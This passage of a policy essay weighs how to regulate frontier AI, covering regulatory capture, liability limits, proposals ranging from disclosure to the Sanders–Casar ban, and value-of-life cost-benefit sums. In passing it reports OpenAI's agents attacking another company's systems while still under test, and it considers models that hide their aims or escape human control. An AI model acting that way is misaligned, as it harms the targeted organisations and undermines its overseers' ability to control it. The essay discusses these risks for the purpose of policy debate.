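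Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, gives some reason to suspect the second. He reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. On the same day Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. That goes too far, because a company that fears private lawsuits has an honest reason to want legal certainty. The September lawsuit shows the fear is realistic. But a law that set the same pace for everyone would give the companies that certainty without letting them choose the pace.

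### Telling protective rules from self-serving ones

A rule that protects the public can also enrich the companies that asked for it, so examining its terms makes more sense than guessing at the companies' motives.

| Question | Suggests protection of the public | Suggests protection of incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Developers whose models could cause a catastrophe | Every developer, however weak its models |
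| Who writes the tests? | A public body that also consults smaller rivals and independent researchers | The leading companies, based on what they already do |
| Who chooses and pays evaluators? | The state, using a levy on the industry | The company under evaluation |
| Can a newcomer reach the frontier? | Yes, by meeting published standards | Only with approval from a body that incumbents control |
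| What happens to open-weight models? | Restrictions depend on what a model can do | A ban that applies whatever a model can do |
| Who decides the pace? | A government, in public | Competitors, in private |

SB 53 does well on coverage and open weights, but it lets each large developer define its own danger thresholds. The White House Accord does not specify an auditor, so a company could use one it pays. A private pacing agreement under an antitrust waiver would fail on the last question, even if everyone who signed it feared extinction.

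A compulsory slowdown is harder to judge. To work, it would have to stop newcomers as well as leaders from building more dangerous models, so it would preserve the companies' present ranking for as long as it lasted. Today's leaders would save on training and keep selling the best models allowed. Governments could remove much of that advantage by taxing the extra profits, or by requiring the leaders to license their models to smaller companies on fair terms. Neither measure would make the slowdown less safe, as long as the licences did not hand over the models themselves. A frontier company that supported a slowdown on those terms would probably not be doing so to protect its profits.

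## What justifies regulating catastrophes that have not happened?

Regulating frontier AI could be a bad idea even if its supporters gain no commercial advantage from it, so anyone who wants to regulate before a catastrophe has to explain why governments should not wait. The usual explanation is that most of the harm would fall on outsiders, the company responsible could not pay for it, nobody could undo it, and developers know more about the danger than the people exposed to it. These reasons would hold even if the executives who give them were hypocrites.

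### Why not wait and sue?

Companies that sell dangerous products normally have a reason to be careful, because the people they injure can sue. Dean Ball, who used to work on AI policy in the Trump administration, thinks this is nearly enough for AI. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, he argues that the common law, which judges build up case by case, already covers harm from AI systems, whereas a statute has long protected internet services from many lawsuits. He would add only disclosure requirements, and would bar states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) attack the September panic from the left and ask why Congress doesn't "just use existing laws".

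This objection is sound for most of the harm AI does now. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the victim can sue and the company can pay. A catastrophe is different because a company can lose no more than it owns, and if everyone died, nobody could sue. The US Department of Transportation values each death that a safety rule prevents at $14.2 million. At that rate, about 92,000 deaths would equal Anthropic's entire market value after its first day of trading. A disaster that killed 92 million people would cost its shareholders no more than one that killed 92,000, so beyond that point the threat of a lawsuit gives them no further reason for caution.

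Criminal law has a different gap, because American law on computer crime mainly punishes people who break into systems intentionally. That suits a human hacker better than a company whose agents attack targets nobody told them to attack. The victims could still sue the company for negligence. Amodei wants both safety laws and liability. In a passage from his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei disagrees with people who think liability alone can ensure safety, but he also says that obeying a safety law should not shield a company from liability if it failed to take reasonable care.

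Lawsuits also come too late for harm that nobody can reverse, such as the spread of an engineered virus. A rule that proves too strict does less lasting damage because a legislature can repeal it. The public also cannot protect itself from a danger it has no way to assess, as when a company tests a model for months in private. If regulators also know less than developers, they have good reason to demand information, but they are likely to make mistakes when they write detailed technical requirements.

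Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an early version of this case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that such capabilities soon spread to other developers. A regulator that acts only after release may therefore be too late. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could see what companies were building, and enforcement, possibly through licences. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio and colleagues went further and argued that developers should have to show that their plans are safe.

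Neither paper could cite an AI catastrophe that had already happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, argued that this was no reason to ignore the risk. It said legislators can also learn from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, and that nobody had to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage it would do. The nuclear comparison makes AI forecasts look more reliable than they are, because physicists had a tested theory of fission and nobody has one for how a superintelligent system would behave. The comparison works better for misuse, such as using AI to engineer a pathogen, because biologists know a good deal about what such a pathogen could do.

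### From disclosure to a ban

The four reasons justify some kind of rule but don't determine how strict it should be. The main American proposals range from requiring companies to publish documents to imposing prison sentences. The order in this table is rough, since a drastic power that a government uses only in emergencies may burden companies less than a moderate rule that applies to every model.

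| Proposal, from mildest to strictest | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure (California's SB 53, already law) | Large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| Testing before release (Amodei, June 2026) | Outsiders test for four dangers, and the government can block or reverse a release |
| Three steps (Amodei, September 2026) | Evaluators work inside companies, democracies limit the pace of progress, then seek agreement with authoritarian states |
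| Five principles (Amodei, November 2026) | The government can also block training and internal use, and new models must wait before improving their successors |
| Shutdown powers (FRONTIER Act) | The commerce secretary can suspend a company's AI development if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Ban (Sanders and Casar, September 2026) | Superintelligence is illegal, and advanced development pauses until a new agency has written rules |

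A proposal fits the danger its supporters describe if it would remove much of that danger. Disclosure suits people who are unsure how large the risk is, because it gives them better evidence with little burden. But it is an inadequate response to Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, because a company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework with weak thresholds and then following it.

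In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough and that frontier AI now resembled cars, aircraft and drugs. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A body like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, would do the testing or license private organisations to do it. The government could block a model only for these four dangers, under safeguards against political favouritism.

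A power to block releases works well against misuse, since criminals can't easily misuse a model they can't get, but it works badly against loss of control, which can happen before release. A failed test flight endangers mainly the aircraft's crew, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July while still being tested, so blocking their release would not have stopped them. Amodei also acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments would then need harsher rules.

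By September Amodei thought that time was close. He wrote that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the July incident, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Of his three steps, only the embedded evaluators could be at work in time, because agreement among democracies needs government support and agreement with China needs years of trust. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his answer that laws take time and companies should set standards together in the meantime. Evaluators who check training as well as finished models might well have noticed a weakness like OpenAI's, but they cannot order a company to stop.

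His five principles of 30 November would give that power to the government. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out most fully:

- Companies must assess the risks of a frontier model before they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed outsiders must test and audit models, and the authorities can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
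- Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model must wait about 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve the next one, and the agency can extend the wait.
- Models that reach set levels of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can stop their training or deployment.

The waiting period is meant to stop AI research from accelerating out of human control. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated its effect using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped to gain at least a year. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

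Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI concluded that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This is true of the wait but not of the last principle, which would let the authorities delay training for as long as safety lagged behind. The time gained would depend on standards nobody has written. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody could write good ones, because scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, and that companies would therefore continue as before "with a stamp of approval". Their objection is serious, since even METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator could refuse approval whenever the tests are inconclusive, but this would amount to a ban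 if they always are.

Shutdown powers work best against dangers that give some warning. They would help if a company ignored evidence that its next model could design a pathogen, but much less if a model hid its aims until it could act on them, or spread within hours. A commerce secretary would be slower than OpenAI's own staff, who in September took two and a half hours to stop a run after an alert.

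Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence without waiting for a warning. Sanders announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the bill, a new agency would have to approve advanced systems before anyone deployed them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

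The early summary of the bill defined superintelligence to include any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some models already on sale arguably do. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, the term meant AI that exceeds humans across most domains or is able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The newer definition is closer to the danger the bill's supporters describe, but it makes the bill depend on catching a system before it reaches that level. The agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and a system able to disempower humanity might be able to prevent this. The pause on advanced development, and Casar's aim of stopping AI from building its own successors, would therefore do more to prevent a catastrophe than the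 ban itself.

The ban is the only proposal strict enough for people who expect catastrophe by default. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path and endorsed the bill, as did Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports their support and describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress. Both men asked for a law that could end their employers' most ambitious projects, so their request at least matches their warning. Amodei rejects a pause or ban, partly because he thinks safe development is possible. If he is right, his milder proposals fit the danger he sees. Hubinger is much less confident that development can be safe, so he has less reason to be satisfied with those proposals.

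### Why slow down now and not in 2023?

Amodei now wants to slow down, but he writes that the pause the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world, deceive people to any significant degree or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

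He similarly argued in his June essay that legislation from 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the most important risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy. He warned that if a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, those that hardly matter can take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the largest risks are not on the list. Laws are much harder to rewrite than company policies. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure first, so that legislators could later use the evidence to write precise rules.

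Amodei is right that a month of delay is more useful to alignment researchers now. In 2023 they had few examples of serious misbehaviour to study, and since July they have had a real attack by a group of agents. But the 2023 letter's signatories wanted to use the time to set up shared safety protocols, outside audits and new regulators, and Amodei's own plan now depends on all three. These take years to build, however weak the models are. The audits that California's legislators cut from SB 53, for example, would not have begun until 2030. Amodei himself criticised Congress in June for being slow, and complained that policy was at least a year behind the technology. If governments are that slow, this work has to start before the danger is obvious. The timing argument therefore counts against pausing in 2023, but hardly at all against preparing then for a later pause.

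The International AI Safety Report, an assessment chaired by Bengio and written by experts from many countries, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Its 2026 edition warns that governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, and may leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described the same dilemma and thought research alone could take decades to resolve it. He suggested treating safety practices like early versions of software, which companies release before they are ready and then keep improving. This suits a new field, but it also lets companies weaken their rules, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

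In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed a better solution: governments would pass strict requirements in advance that would take effect automatically once AI reached certain levels of capability, and would relax if progress slowed. Such a law would have imposed almost no burden while models were weak, which addresses Amodei's worry about pointless duties. Legislators would still have had to choose the right capabilities to watch, so the law would not have resolved his worry about missing the real risks. But cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control were already on most lists of AI dangers in 2023, and they are three of the four dangers on his list today.

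### What is a small reduction in risk worth?

American regulators routinely weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it should prevent. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* explains how they put a dollar value on those deaths. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, and that sum is the "value of a statistical life." The Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million, and *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives $14.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services.

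Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all 340 million Americans, and a rule removes one hundredth of that risk. The probability falls by 1 in 10,000, which saves 34,000 lives in expectation. At $14.2 million each, those lives are worth about $483 billion, far more than the benefits of most safety rules.

Suppose the same rule lowers the probability by only one in a billion. It then saves about a third of one life, worth $4.8 million, which is less than the $5 million a year that a single company paid to comply in the invented example of regulatory capture. Both calculations use the same danger, population and dollar value of a life, so the 100,000-fold difference between their results comes entirely from the guess about how well the rule works.

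It is more informative to turn the sum round and ask how much a rule must reduce the risk to be worth its cost.

| Total cost of the rule | Reduction in risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 48 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 480,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 4,800 |

The cost in the first row would cover twenty companies paying $5 million each. Almost anyone who takes the danger seriously should consider a disclosure law worthwhile at that price. If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, a slowdown that cost the economy $1 trillion would have to remove about a fiftieth of that risk to be worthwhile. That is still a small share, but supporters of a slowdown should be able to explain how it would achieve that reduction.

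The method becomes unreliable for large changes in risk. At the official rate, removing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is worth $1,420 to each American, which many people could pay, but removing a 1% risk would be worth $142,000 each, which is more than most could pay. The sum also leaves out people outside the United States and people not yet born, and including them would strengthen the case for strict rules. But it assumes that a rule cannot increase the risk. If a rule drove research to a less careful country and raised the risk by 1 in 10,000, the result would be a loss of $483 billion by the same calculation.

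### Can anyone know the probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not use estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe at all. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but no comparable theory of AI exists. The estimates therefore rest on forecasters' judgement, and nobody can check how good that judgement is for very rare events, because a forecaster who always exaggerates such risks will seldom be detected. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

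Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* after the 2023 extinction statement. They compare the argument for acting against a catastrophe that has not happened with Pascal's wager. Pascal thought it rational to believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the cost of wrongly disbelieving was infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the same reasoning could justify almost anything. They also argue that if AI researchers found extinction plausible, they would want to halt all AI research or have governments control it like nuclear weapons research. Most researchers wanted neither, so Richards and colleagues inferred that they did not find extinction plausible. This extends the charge of insincerity to a whole profession. The evidence has since changed, because some researchers at frontier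 companies now endorse a bill with penalties modelled on nuclear law.

The comparison with Pascal does not apply to the sum above, which uses a finite loss. Most people who warn about AI do not rely on tiny probabilities either, since the median researcher in the largest survey gave extinction or something equally bad a 5% chance. But that figure estimates the danger, and the sum requires an estimate of how much a particular law would reduce it. No survey has collected such estimates, and the reduction is even harder to judge than the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger against precise claims about a law's benefits than against the claim that the danger is real.

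A government that does nothing also relies on a guess. If it rejects a $10 billion rule because of the cost, it is assuming that the rule would reduce the risk by less than 1 in 480,000, and it has no better evidence for that than its opponents have for a larger number. The argument from liberty has a similar weakness, because the public has not consented to the risk either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. Disclosure, incident reports and secure storage of models meet that standard, but a ban is worth its enormous cost only if the danger is substantial and the ban would reduce it.

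Richards and colleagues cite asteroids as an example of an unlikely disaster that people sensibly neglect. But governments pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to test whether the impact would change its course. Governments spend modestly on this, mostly to find out whether a threat exists, and the equivalent for AI is disclosure and testing.

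### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give a broader reason to avoid strict rules. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions take a long time to adopt a new technology however quickly it improves. That will give people time to notice and correct problems. They argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands will fail, since many developers will eventually be able to build any given model. Until then, it will concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies never making a mistake. They think governments should instead prepare society to withstand harm, for example by strengthening computer security or making dangerous biological materials harder to obtain.

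Slow adoption offers less protection than it did when they wrote. OpenAI's agents were still inside OpenAI when they attacked Hugging Face, so the attack did not depend on any business adopting them. Adoption is also fastest in AI research, because the developers are their own first customers. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* said in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. Sixteen months later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The Brookings commentary also accepted that protective measures would become necessary as AI approached general intelligence, so by its own reasoning there is now a stronger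 case for starting on them.

Richards and colleagues relied on checkpoints, where people could intervene, rather than on slow adoption. They argued that AI cannot maintain itself without people who mine metals, build power stations and lay cables. An AI system would therefore have reason to preserve humanity until machines could do all this work, and people could intervene at each step before then. This is a good argument against sudden extinction by a system acting alone. It applies less to a catastrophe that kills millions, which would not require a fully automated economy. Checkpoints are also useful only if someone is watching them and has the authority to act, and rules on testing and blocking would provide both.

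Preparing society is much easier to justify than relying on preparation alone. In computer security, defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Amodei points out that in biology, attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the damage can be far worse. Stopping a pandemic may take months even with a vaccine, whereas withholding a model that can design the virus takes one decision. No amount of preparation would help much against an AI system that outwitted the people preparing.

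The two approaches can also support each other. Anthropic's June framework combined duties for developers with investment in society's ability to withstand biological and other dangers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Slower AI development would give society more time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies most to indefinite rules, because a restriction that only a few companies can satisfy concentrates more power the longer it lasts and becomes harder to enforce each year as chips get cheaper.

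### The cost of waiting for cures

Slower progress also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, any slowdown will lead to some deaths that faster progress would have prevented.

Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, roughly a third of all deaths worldwide. A year's delay would then result in 20 million more deaths, or 0.25% of the world's eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. That is less than a fortieth of the risk Hubinger sees. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should oppose a year's delay even if it removed the danger completely.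 The two can therefore agree about the medical benefits and still favor opposite policies without either being callous.

The true harm from delay is probably smaller. Medical researchers would still have existing models, and slowing frontier development need not affect narrower tools for biology. Amodei says drugs spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and to approve very effective treatments faster. If such reforms shortened the process by two years, many patients would get new drugs sooner even if the AI that designed them arrived a year late.

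The 60-day wait would risk less. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If it delayed these benefits by as long, about seven million people would die as a result, on the same assumption, and the wait would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile.
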